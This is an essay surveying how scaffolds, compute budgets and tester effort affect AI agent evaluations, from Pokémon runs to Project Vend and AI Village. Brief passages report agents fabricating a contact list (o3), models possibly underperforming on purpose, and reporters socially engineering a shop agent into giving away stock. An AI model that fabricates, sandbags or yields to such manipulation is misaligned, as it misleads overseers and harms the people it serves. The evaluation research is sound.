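The longest public experiment with scaffolds began as entertainment in early 2025, when Anthropic promoted a live stream of Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing *Pokémon Red*, a children's game from the 1990s. The player explores towns and caves, fights battles, and collects eight badges before facing a final series of opponents. Claude spent weeks lost in places that children get through in an afternoon. Joel Z, a software engineer with no connection to Google, then started a similar stream of Gemini 2.5 Pro playing *Pokémon Blue*, an almost identical game. By spring, Gemini had got nearly twice as far as Claude with about a third as many actions, and Google employees publicised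 the lead.

But Claude and Gemini had very different help. Claude received a screenshot with a grid of coordinates over it, and a tool that walked the character to any reachable spot on the screen. It kept notes because its record could not hold the whole game. Gemini's screenshots had more detailed text labels, and it received a text map of the areas it had explored. For mazes, it could call on a second copy of Gemini, which was told to follow a standard route-finding method and could plan a path across a whole explored map. Claude's tool only worked within the visible screen, so Claude had to work out for itself how to get round a long wall.

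Joel Z changed Gemini's scaffold during the game and said the stream was not evidence that Gemini was the better player. Gemini finished the game in May 2025. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a blog post by a follower of the stream, recounts that Claude finished only in May 2026, with a newer model, Opus 4.7. By then Joel Z had gradually removed Gemini's helpers, and about two months before Claude's win, Gemini had finished the game without the map, the prepared route-finder or a helper for boulder puzzles, in a scaffold roughly comparable to Claude's.

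Gemini's lead was therefore about a year with the rich scaffold and about two months when the scaffolds were similar. This suggests that the scaffold accounted for much of the original lead, but the comparison is imperfect because the later Gemini runs used newer models and Gemini could still write its own route-finding programs. Gemini also had better vision from the start. According to the post, Claude's vision in 2026 was only as good as Gemini's had been a year earlier.

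The earlier Claude models show how one weakness can hide how a model would handle the rest of a game. Opus 4.5 spent more than 50,000 steps in an office building because it treated items on the floor as worthless, and one of them was the key card it needed. The scaffold labelled such items, but the model still ignored them. Opus 4.6 reached a cave near the end of the game in about 30,000 steps, then stayed there for months. It had to push boulders onto switches to get out, but it did not recognise the switches.

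The post attributes the failure to poor vision. A commenter disagreed, saying that Opus 4.6 could see that the tile looked unusual and sometimes considered whether it was a switch, but usually dismissed it as decoration. If the commenter is right, poor reasoning was part of the cause. A scaffold that labelled the tile "switch" would have fixed the problem either way, so its success would not have shown which explanation was correct.

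David Hershey, the Anthropic employee who runs the stream, changed the scaffold when Opus 4.7 took over. He added a tool for zooming in on part of the screen and another for storing screenshots, and let Claude press more buttons in a turn. He had earlier removed some help, including a second copy of Claude that criticised the first one's play. Nobody reran the older models in the new scaffold, so it is uncertain how much the model and the scaffold each contributed. The best evidence that the model itself contributed is that Opus 4.7 could see the switches without zooming in. Its lower step count is a poor measure of progress, because each step could now contain more button presses.

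A model may not use a tool it is given. *Research Notes*, an account of running several 2025 models on *Pokémon Red*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly ever called a navigation tool after the experimenter switched it on.

### An attempt to separate the model from the scaffold

In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) set out to replace such streams with a proper comparison. They describe each system by its tools, its memory, the feedback it receives, any extra training, and what it shows the model about the game. They then ran five models in the same scaffold on the opening of another game, *Pokémon Emerald*, up to the first badge, which took an average human player 1 hour 22 minutes.

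Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest of the five models, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also finished every time, but took from about 6 to 21 hours. The models used the same scaffold, so it alone cannot explain the difference. But the game kept running while the models were thinking, so the times reflect how fast a model responds as well as how well it plays. The scaffold might also have suited some models better than others.

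Without a scaffold, leading models completed almost none of the route. They wandered, repeated actions that had failed, and got stuck in conversations. Agents in the coding scaffolds Claude Code, Codex and Google's equivalent also failed, losing track of their progress over thousands of decisions. The same models succeeded in the scaffold that Karten and colleagues had built for the game, which included a route-finding program and separate helpers for battles, puzzles and checking whether the agent had met its goals.

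This is the clearest case of scaffolds making the difference between failure and success. It also limits how far METR's finding applies, because a scaffold that is excellent for programming can be poor for a long game. Anyone who tested these models only in Claude Code or Codex could have concluded that they couldn't reach the first badge.

Newer models need less help. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a 2004 remake of *Red*, in a minimal scaffold that gave it only images of the screen. Earlier Claude models had struggled with that game even when given extra tools. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* contrasts this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which needed an overlay to make sense of the game's world.

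In October, *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly several models could finish games using OpenCode, a general coding scaffold. Three of them reached the first badge in *Pokémon Blue*. Opus 5 took about 160,000 frames of game time, GPT-5.6 Sol about 283,000 and Grok 4.6 about 477,000, compared with a human record of about 40,000. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, got stuck much earlier. The results show that a scaffold built for the game is no longer necessary to reach the first badge, though they do not prove that the new models have overcome the problem Karten and colleagues found, because *Blue* and *Emerald* are different games.

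### Whether a rich scaffold reveals ability or replaces it

People who favour rich scaffolds argue that a bare model is at an artificial disadvantage because it lacks abilities that a child playing *Pokémon* has, such as remembering yesterday's session and seeing at a glance which squares are walls. A model that cannot read old pixel art may still be able to plan a route, and text labels let a tester find out. Nobody uses a language model without some scaffold, so a test with hardly any help may measure a system that no one would choose to run.

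The opposing argument is that each helper compensates for something the model cannot do. *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*, a blogger's account of repeating Fable 5's run, points out that many builders read exact positions from the game's memory, so the model never has to find its way by sight. The result then measures the engineer and the model together. Engineers also improve their scaffolds by watching where the agent gets stuck in that same game. A helper for boulder puzzles contains what a person learned about them and would not help an agent file expenses.

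In the winning entry in a competition that Karten and colleagues ran, a language model broke the game into smaller goals and wrote a script for each. The team then trained small neural networks to imitate the scripts and improved them through practice. The finished system reached the first badge in about 40 minutes, more than twice as fast as the best entry that relied on a language model throughout. This result is good evidence that a language model can help build a fast player, but not that the model can play that fast itself.

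Most help falls between these extremes and can be judged, like prompts and human help, by how much of the task it does. If a door is labeled "door", the model doesn't have to recognize it but still has to navigate to it. A route-finding program takes over the navigation too. Gemini's route-finding helper is harder to judge. A copy of Gemini worked out the path, but a person had told it which method to use, so the run showed that Gemini could carry out the method, not that it would have thought of it.

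Testers can check how much a scaffold contributes by putting a weaker model in it. If the weaker model does just as well, the scaffold probably accounts for most of the success. In the PokeAgent scaffold, the models' times varied widely, so the choice of model mattered, but without a scaffold the models made almost no progress. When success depends on both, testers can't meaningfully credit, say, 60% of it to the model and 40% to the scaffold.

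Another check is whether a scaffold also helps on new tasks. The agents in *Self-Harness* improved on tasks they had not used for rewriting their scaffolds, which suggests that the changes were more than a list of answers. No human engineer or stronger model helped with the rewriting, so the improvement came from the model's own work. The gains that Hao and colleagues measured are harder to credit to GPT-5 mini, because a much stronger model wrote its scaffolds. The scaffolds that GPT-5 mini wrote itself did not beat the human designs in most areas.

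Even with a bare scaffold, models have outside help on famous games because they have read guides to them. In the *FireRed* replication, Fable 5 wrote down the name of an item 141 turns before the game showed it. *The Brave Wanderer*, a follow-up by the same blogger, attributes half of the model's fluency to memorised guides, though this is an impression rather than a measurement. It also describes a new test on a fan-made game from January 2026, for which the model had read no guide. The unfamiliar game is a better test of whether the model can work out what to do on its own.

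Help can also make an agent do worse and hide what it can do. On a level of *SuperTux*, a free platform game, Fujinuma and colleagues gave models an example of a slow but successful run and asked them to improve it. Their versions all finished within 12% of the original time. When six of the models started without the example, five found routes about four to five times as fast as their own improved versions. The sixth, GLM 5.2, never reached the end of the level without the example.

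## How compute limits and low effort hide ability

An agent with a suitable scaffold can still fail because either the tester or the agent itself ends the run too soon. Rerunning the same agent with a larger budget or a different instruction can show whether either was the cause.

### Scores as a function of spending

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task, rather than during training. A capability curve plots a model's score against the test-time compute it is allowed to use, measured in tokens, hours or dollars. AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that if the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

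Testers can draw the whole curve from one set of long runs. Suppose five runs of an agent have a limit of 10 million tokens each, and four of them solve the task, after 0.5, 1.5, 4 and 8 million tokens. The score is 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 2 million, 60% at 5 million and 80% at 10 million. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the technical paper behind much of AISI's work on budgets, define the score of a single run at budget t as:

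S(t) = s if κ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

Here s is the run's final score, and κ is the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. The curve is the average of S(t) over all runs. A run that needs 8 million tokens to succeed therefore counts as a failure at a budget of 5 million, just like a run that gives a wrong answer.

McFadyen and colleagues decide whether a curve has flattened by measuring its slope between half the maximum token budget and the full budget. They call growth weak if the slope is below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. A score that rises from 60% at 5 million tokens to 61% at 10 million has a slope of 1/log₁₀2, or about 3.3 percentage points per tenfold increase, so that curve is still rising. Even a flat curve does not establish a ceiling on ability, because a different scaffold might raise the score.

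In July 2026, METR compared ways of reducing a capability curve to one number. Most benchmarks report the score at a fixed level of spending. Testers can also report the score at the plateau, where further spending hardly helps, or the spending needed to reach a fixed score. The choice can change which agent looks better.

| Spending per task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 20% |
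| $10 | 50% | 50% |
| $100 | 52% | 70% |
| $1,000 | 52% | 71% |

Agent A leads by 20 points at $1 per task, but agent B leads by 19 at the plateau. Agent A reaches 40% for less money but can't reach 60% at any budget. METR considers the score at fixed spending good enough when curves flatten early. However, some curves never flatten, and the cost of reaching a fixed score is undefined for agents that can't reach it.

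Rankings also reverse in practice when agents are given more time. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft, with a median time limit of eight hours. They also ran six of the models at shorter limits. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time. The two were level at a quarter, and Fable led by 10 points at the full limit.

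People who pay for an agent may care most about cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If 20 runs at $1 each produce one success, that success costs $20. If 20 runs at $5 each produce ten, each success costs $10, and if 20 runs at $20 each produce eleven, each costs about $36. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* credits the measure to the security firm Irregular and suggests setting the budget where cost per success is lowest. That is sensible for a buyer, but in this example it would mean stopping at $5 a run, which would hide the eleventh success.

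### One long run or several short ones

Extra compute can extend one run, which researchers call serial spending, or allow more attempts, which they call parallel spending. With a longer run, an agent filing an expense report can notice that a receipt is missing and go back. A new attempt helps more if the agent misunderstood the form from the start.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that shared the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, splitting the budget raised the success rate from 42% to 61%. On SWE-Bench Pro, where agents repair software, the rate rose only from 67% to 70%, because each attempt needs many tokens to make progress. The 61% and 70% figures are pass@10 scores, so achieving them in practice requires someone to pick out the right answer from the ten runs.

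Cole and colleagues avoided that assumption by letting agents choose between attempts using the test cases they had. On five engineering tasks, a half-length run scored 9.7 points less than a full run. Choosing the better of two half-length runs recovered 4.0 of those points, so a single full run still scored 5.7 points higher.

Much longer runs can have the opposite result. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on problems where every submission receives a score, and restarted any agent that stopped early. They used the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, to compare the agents' progress with that of independent attempts.

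The best of n independent attempts beats the best of m with probability n/(n + m), because the highest score is equally likely to come from any of the n + m attempts. The odds of n/m correspond to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(n/m) Elo points, so making ten times as many attempts always adds 400 points. At first, several agents gained more than this from a longer session. Later they all gained less, so it would have been better to spend the tokens on fresh attempts.

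On a puzzle about packing shapes, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens scored 264 points higher than one long session and 355 points higher than ten short ones. The best session length depends on the task and the model, and Cole and colleagues used newer models. A tester who tries only one way of dividing the tokens may therefore underestimate an agent, even with plenty of tokens.

### What larger budgets added

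AISI found that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks, TerminalBench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, a budget of up to 5 million tokens improved performance by about 22%.

These figures overstate the error in most published software scores, which often come from tests with larger budgets. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that published tests allow up to about 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench and 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Exceeding those budgets added only 1.3 and 0.3 percentage points, respectively. Exceeding the usual budget added about 12 points each on Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

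The scoring was also generous, because a run could submit up to 999 answers and needed only one to be correct. In half the runs, the model was also told whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, going beyond the usual budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The large-budget scores are therefore better evidence that a model can find a correct answer than that it will give a user that answer.

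Security tasks provide a stronger case, because breaking into a test system gives the agent clear confirmation of success. AISI found that agents solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. At the 50-million limit, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, so a smaller cap would have saved little on any one run.

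### Why long tasks run out of tokens first

Tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens. AISI examined 211 software tasks and 78 security tasks and found that the tokens needed rise as a power of the time a person needs, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, while the agent still gets a full attempt at the short ones. For example, no model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours.

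AISI says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work millions and a week's work billions. That growth is much steeper than its fitted exponents imply. A working week has 2,400 minutes, so with an exponent of 1.0, a week's work would take millions or tens of millions of tokens. The fitted range is the better guide, though it may be too low for very hard tasks, because the token use is known only for tasks that some agent has solved.

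*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) has the same weakness. Its exponent of 0.64 for GPT-5.4 on mathematical programming puzzles comes only from puzzles the model solved at least half the time.

Estimates of a model's time horizon depend heavily on the token budget. AISI fits an S-shaped curve to success rates on security tasks of different lengths to find the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For leading models, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The budget also changes how fast horizons appear to grow from one model to the next.

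AISI describes the success rates behind these estimates as "token-censored". In medical statistics, a patient is censored if the study ends before their outcome is known, and analysts do not record that patient as dead. But under McFadyen and colleagues' formula, a run cut off by the token limit counts as a failure at that budget, and AISI appears to calculate its horizons the same way.

Suppose an agent attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds four times, gives a wrong answer three times, and reaches the compute limit before finishing three times. If the unfinished runs count as failures, the agent's score is 40%, but without the limit its success rate could have been anywhere from 40% to 70%. The score measures how often the agent succeeds within the budget, and is only a lower bound on how often it could succeed with more compute.

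The 14-hour estimate is less reliable than the 2-hour one. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the set as of May 2026 took 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, 14 hours is longer than any task it tested.

AISI knows the 2.5-million-token cap understates ability but keeps it to compare models over time. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. With the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed it, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time, so the cap had caused the earlier failures on that task.

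### Where more compute helps little

On HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions against doctors' criteria, every model levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. Raising the budget to 10 million added 0.3 points. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work. An agent can run a program and read the error message, but it has no such way to test medical advice. McFadyen and colleagues say that their scaffold or the grading may also explain why scores levelled off.

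The results of *AutoDataBench* (2026) fit AISI's explanation. The model Kimi K3 had to write training tasks of the right difficulty for another model. Its score rose from 0.184 with 45 minutes to 0.541 with 180 minutes, mainly because it set the difficulty better. It could do this only by running the other model on a draft task, checking how often that model passed, and adjusting the task.

More time can increase an agent's successes without revealing a new skill. In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to break encryption schemes. Raising its time limit from two hours to sixteen increased its successes on the first tier of tasks from 42 to 47 out of 49. The paper attributes the gains to time for building and running attacks rather than to greater skill at finding weaknesses. This distinction matters for research on the model's reasoning, but it makes little difference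 to someone whose scheme has been broken.

An agent that runs out of time may still be far from finishing. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), 518 of 660 unresolved runs reached the 90-minute limit while the agent was still working. Their average partial scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.35 across models, where 1 is complete. Some of these agents might have finished with more time, but the cut-off alone is weak evidence that they would have.

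Researchers disagree about how common plateaus are. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, another AISI study, found no plateaus in simulated network attacks. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports one for models from every release period it examined. Both can be right, because where a curve flattens depends on the task and the model.

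Switching to a newer model does not reliably fix a particular failure either. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

### Agents that stop before the limit

Extra time doesn't help an agent that stops early. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gave agents ten hours to improve a small language model through further training, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped after two or three hours. Longer runs scored higher within each scaffold, though this may be because agents kept going when their training was going well. *PostTrainBench* also tried a 20-hour limit but dropped it because agents often stopped before the tenth hour.

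Raising a model's reasoning setting does not reliably improve its score. In the same study, the high setting raised GPT-5.3 Codex's score from 13.8% to 17.8%, but GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored lower on high (17.2%) than on medium (19.7%). The high setting nearly doubled that model's token use, and the researchers suspect it did worse because the scaffold had to shorten its record more often.

Cole and colleagues found that Claude models tend to use a fairly constant share of whatever time they have. Fable 5.2 used 82% to 88% of every time limit, from a few minutes to many hours. To find out whether the stated limit itself affects performance, they told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had four hours in some runs and eight in others, with the same tools and task.

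Opus scored 14.3 points higher on aircraft design (95% interval 8.2 to 20.7) and 7.1 points higher on forecasting storm surges with the eight-hour limit than with the shorter one. The shorter limit lowered the scores even though no run in either group reached its limit and about four in five of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours. GLM-5.3, by contrast, did just as well on the aircraft task with eight hours as with sixteen.

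METR warns that the first hour of a day-long run is not equivalent to a run with a one-hour limit, because an agent may plan differently if it knows how long it has. A tester who takes low-budget scores from partway through long runs may therefore get a different capability curve from one who runs the agent separately at each budget.

### Prompts and scaffolds that raise effort

In June 2026, four researchers tested how much longer or better simple changes could make an agent work. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, had to write a prompt that would make a smaller model produce poems a judge liked. The judge was another copy of Opus 4.6 with hidden preferences, which the agent could learn only by submitting poems for scoring. The agent had a budget of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 scores, and it used a smaller share of the larger budgets.

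The researchers first changed the instructions to tell the agent that the judge's preferences were learnable, that near-perfect results were possible, and that a middling score was far from the best. This raised the final result without making the agent use more of its budget. With GPT-5.5 as the agent and a budget of 1,000, the result rose from 0.133 to 0.412 on a normalised scale.

They then tried four changes to the scaffold at the largest budget, with mixed results:

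- A loop that answered each submission with an order to work harder achieved little. In 13 of 15 runs, the agent wrote that it had run out of improvements, and on average more than half the budget was left.
- A rule that withheld the final evaluation until the agent had used 95% of its budget made it waste scores. It submitted old prompts again in very large batches.
- Replacing the agent after each submission with a fresh copy, which received a summary and the earlier results, worked well.
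- Shortening the agent's record every 40,000 tokens also worked well.

Fresh copies and the new instructions together roughly doubled the result at each budget, a large elicitation gap given that neither change gave the agent information about the judge's taste. A long prompt urging the agent to really try did not help. But the new instructions did include the fact that a near-perfect solution exists, which users often don't know. The experiments also covered only one kind of task, with five judges.

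### Refusals and unfinished work

An agent may also refuse a task it could do, so a refusal is little evidence of inability. For example, the expense agent might decline to log in with the reporter's password because its developer trained it not to handle other people's credentials.

Testers of dangerous skills sometimes remove the safeguards that make a model refuse. Irregular did this in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and warned that the results do not directly describe how people could misuse the released model. A customer should count refusals as failures, but someone estimating what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model should not, because the thief could try to remove the safeguards too.

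Reporting refusals separately from failures lets readers see an agent's success rate both on all tasks and on the tasks it attempts. If an agent refuses 30 tasks out of 100, completes 35 and fails 35, it succeeds on 35% of all tasks and 50% of those it attempts. The 50% figure can mislead if the agent refuses mostly hard tasks, so METR recommends measuring both how often an agent answers and how often it is right.

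An agent that hands back unfinished work is easier to test, because the tester can reply "continue". If the agent then completes the job, it had the ability. A model may also underperform on purpose. AISI investigated this possibility in 2025.

### How hard the tester tried

Testers often give agents far less time or money than the people they are compared with. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a blog post by METR researchers, proposes a standard of adequate labour. Under this standard, an agent should be able to spend tokens until its performance levels off or, if cost matters, until it has spent more than a person would cost. In PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers, the human participants had four times as long as the agents. In WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems, paying a person to do the work would cost hundreds of dollars, but agents spend a few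 dollars at most.

Money is the main reason evaluators limit compute. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that a leaderboard covering nine models and nine benchmarks cost $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or less than $2 a run. An attempt at an OWE-Bench task costs about $105 with Fable 5.2 and $235 with Astra, so eight attempts at all 26 tasks cost about $22,000 and $49,000, excluding hardware. Time is also short. AISI's *Optimal stopping* points out that thorough tests take longer while developers release models faster. AISI has released a tool that saves compute by ending tests once the estimates are precise enough.

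The time people spend on prompts, tools and scaffolds also matters, but few reports state it. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used one simple scaffold for every benchmark, so they call their results a conservative lower bound. After GPT-5.2-Codex failed to carry out complete attacks, Irregular acknowledged in *Model Evaluation* that finding the model's upper limit might require other scaffolds and more elicitation. That possibility makes the failure weaker evidence about the model, but the disclosure makes the result more useful than one reported without any account of the testers' effort.

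One way to increase the effort is to let outsiders compete. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes a public hacking contest in which teams were invited to enter their own agents. Two teams entered four agents, and the best finished in the top 10% of a field with more than 8,000 human teams. But with only two teams entering agents, the contest was far from an exhaustive search for the best one.

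### Is persistence an ability?

An agent that stops early may be unable to do more, or it may only lack the disposition to continue. The experiment with Opus 5.5 supports the second explanation. The agent designed better aircraft when its instructions contained a larger number, so it already had the necessary skill. It would also have this skill under Harding and Sharadin's definition of ability, which is based on what a model would do if it "tried".

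But working productively for a long time also requires skill. An agent has to keep track of what it has tried, recognise a dead end and think of something new. When Liu and colleagues made agents continue, the agents still improved, but eventually more slowly than fresh attempts would have. The best human contestants on similar programming problems kept improving for days and overtook the agents. In the poetry experiments, telling the agent to continue helped little, while a fresh copy with a short record did much better. This suggests that part of the problem was using a long record, which encouragement cannot fix.

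Unused budget doesn't necessarily mean that an agent made too little effort. In *BABA-Bench*, Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026) gave agents up to 150 actions to arrange medical care for simulated patients, which included tasks such as finding out which insurer pays and getting the patient's consent. Gemini 3.7 Flash took only about 46 steps on average and passed 29.8% of its runs. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a verified route through each case, their pass rates rose from 29.8% to 91.5% and from 44.0% to 97.2%. The models could carry out the steps but often failed to find them. More persistence might have helped them search, or they might have used the extra actions on the wrong offices.

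A tester can begin to separate the two explanations by changing the instructions in stages. If a bare "continue" or a longer deadline is enough, the agent mainly lacked the disposition to keep working. If it succeeds only with a fresh record, the model has the skills for each part of the job but has trouble sustaining them, which the scaffold can make up for. If it must be given the route, it has not shown that it can do the whole task. An attacker can add a longer deadline or a restart loop in a few minutes, so safety testers should try both before treating early stopping as a limit on the agent's ability.

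## Well-known public failures and what later runs showed

After an agent fails in public, somebody often tries a similar task later. Whether a success then shows that the first report was wrong depends on what changed between the two runs.

### Two kinds of rerun

Suppose an agent files 2 expense claims out of 10, and a year later a newer model with an upload tool files 9. These results don't show how much of the improvement came from the tool. If the older model would have filed 8 with the tool, the first test badly understated its ability. If it would still have filed only 2, the first test was accurate and the improvement came from the new model.

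Only a rerun of the same model under better conditions measures its elicitation gap. Most reruns of academic studies used a newer model under the old conditions, which measures progress between models. When both the model and the conditions change, as in the Pokémon streams, the result mixes the two effects. Most public cases change both, because a team that wants a working product has good reason to upgrade the model and repair the scaffold together.

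### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers on Slack. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, restocked the shelves and played the part of the wholesaler.

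Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also sold metal cubes at a loss. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its staff discount, it announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

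Anthropic thought many of these mistakes very likely happened because Sonnet 3.7 lacked scaffolding, such as more careful prompts and customer-tracking software. To test that explanation, Anthropic would have had to give the model that scaffolding and change nothing else.

In the second phase, Claudius switched to Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and got new instructions and better tools, according to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025). It could always see what its stock had cost, compare suppliers in a web browser, and collect payment before ordering. The business opened machines in New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare.

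One of the most effective changes was a rule that Claudius had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Sonnet 3.7 might well have benefited from this rule too, since it had often quoted prices without researching them, but Anthropic doesn't report separate results for Sonnet 3.7 with the full set of new tools. The staff who bought from Claudius had also grown tired of pressing it for deals. The second phase is good evidence that an agent could run the shop better by late 2025, but it doesn't measure how much the first phase understated the older model's ability.

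Some of the new scaffolding may even have done harm. Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline on Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the executive tripled the number of refunds. It also refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic points out that the two agents used the same underlying model and shared many of the same blind spots.

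### The Wall Street Journal test

Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters try the set-ups from both phases in their newsroom. According to the Journal's account, which To Vima republished, the agreement was made in mid-November 2025 and the business was bankrupt after three weeks. Claudius gave away nearly all its stock within days, according to a passage quoted in NextDraft's *Bottom of the News*, including a PlayStation 5 that someone had talked it into buying for marketing. It also ordered a live fish. *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering* (Toohey, 2025) puts the final loss at more than $1,000, although the Journal's headline mentioned only hundreds of dollars.

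The reporters were trying to trick Claudius, so the loss mainly reflects how well it resisted manipulation. A shop open to the public needs that resistance, so the failure should count fully against any plan to let Claudius serve the public unsupervised. The loss is weaker evidence about whether Claudius could order stock and set prices for customers who were not trying to cheat it.

In *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, Wilkins presented the test as a reason to doubt that AI was ready to revolutionise the economy, and described the agent as Anthropic's most advanced model. But Anthropic had built the phase-one set-up around Sonnet 3.7, which was about nine months old by then. If the reporters used that set-up with its original model, they ran part of the test on an outdated system.

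The same reporters had access to two scaffolds, and running one model in both would have shown how much the newer scaffold helped. Anthropic's report doesn't include that comparison.

### The San Francisco store

In April 2026, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna a real shop in San Francisco. NDTV's *Andon Market* lists a three-year lease, a budget of $100,000, a credit card and two human employees. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude models, as Claudius did, but its job is much larger and includes hiring staff and choosing what kind of shop to run.

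In *On Running a Real Business*, posted 13 days after the shop opened, Luna reported growing revenue but warned that novelty would bring people in only once. By mid-September the shop was losing money fast, and the news site SFGate found no customers when it visited, according to Slashdot's summary, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* also reports losses but says the employees were content.

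These losses are hard to interpret because nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager. New shops often lose money, and a person with the same lease and budget might have done no better. An incident in August shows a more specific weakness. Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten its own written policy and needed a reminder. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, adds that people reviewed the decision and carried it out, so the headlines gave the agent too much credit.

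Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that its agent, Luna, is very good at a single task but gets somewhat overwhelmed by a hundred at once. Andon Labs could test whether this explains Luna's problems by dividing the shop's work among several copies of the same model. If the shop then did better, the improvement would be an elicitation gap. Only the original run is public so far.

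Early reports can also overstate an agent's success. In May, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described a Stockholm café two weeks after another Andon agent, Mona, began running it. Luna's revenue was also growing at about that stage, so two weeks is too short to distinguish regular customers from curious visitors.

### AI Village

From April to December 2025, the research group AI Digest gave 19 models a total of 16 open-ended goals, such as raising money for charity or building an audience for a blog. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes a deliberately general scaffold that gave each agent a computer, internet access, a Google account and a group chat with the other agents. The agents worked two hours each weekday at first, and later four.

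In one of the project's major failures, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. The other agents believed the list existed, and the search for it wasted more than eight hours. In another, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks failing to list a product for sale because it kept clicking in the wrong place. Gemini concluded that the system was broken and published a plea for help from a "trapped AI".

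Tekofsky warns that the general scaffold may understate what the models can do at particular tasks. An agent that can send email through a direct connection may struggle to find the right buttons in Gmail. Memory may also have hurt performance. Gemini had recorded its earlier misclicks as system errors, so it predicted more of them, and a copy without those records might not have. Neither the scaffold nor memory accounts for the contact list that o3 made up.

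AI Digest ran a few experiments in which one agent pursued a Village goal alone. The lone agent was typically about as effective as the whole group, which suggests that the help and interference from other agents roughly cancelled out. These experiments come close to a rerun with the same model, but they changed only whether other agents were present, and nobody gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a direct way to list its product.

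The evidence on newer models is better because Claude Opus 4.5 and the older Sonnet 3.7 worked on some of the same goals in the same environment. Opus 4.5 played 15 matches in a chess tournament and made 18 exhibits for a digital museum, while Sonnet 3.7 completed 8 of each. These figures show progress between models, but not how much more Sonnet 3.7 could have done with better tools.

### Two fundraisers

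Even a seemingly objective measure, such as the amount an agent raises for charity, can be misleading, as AI Village's two fundraisers show. In 2025 the agents raised about $2,000. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that a group of more capable agents raised only $510 in the second fundraiser.

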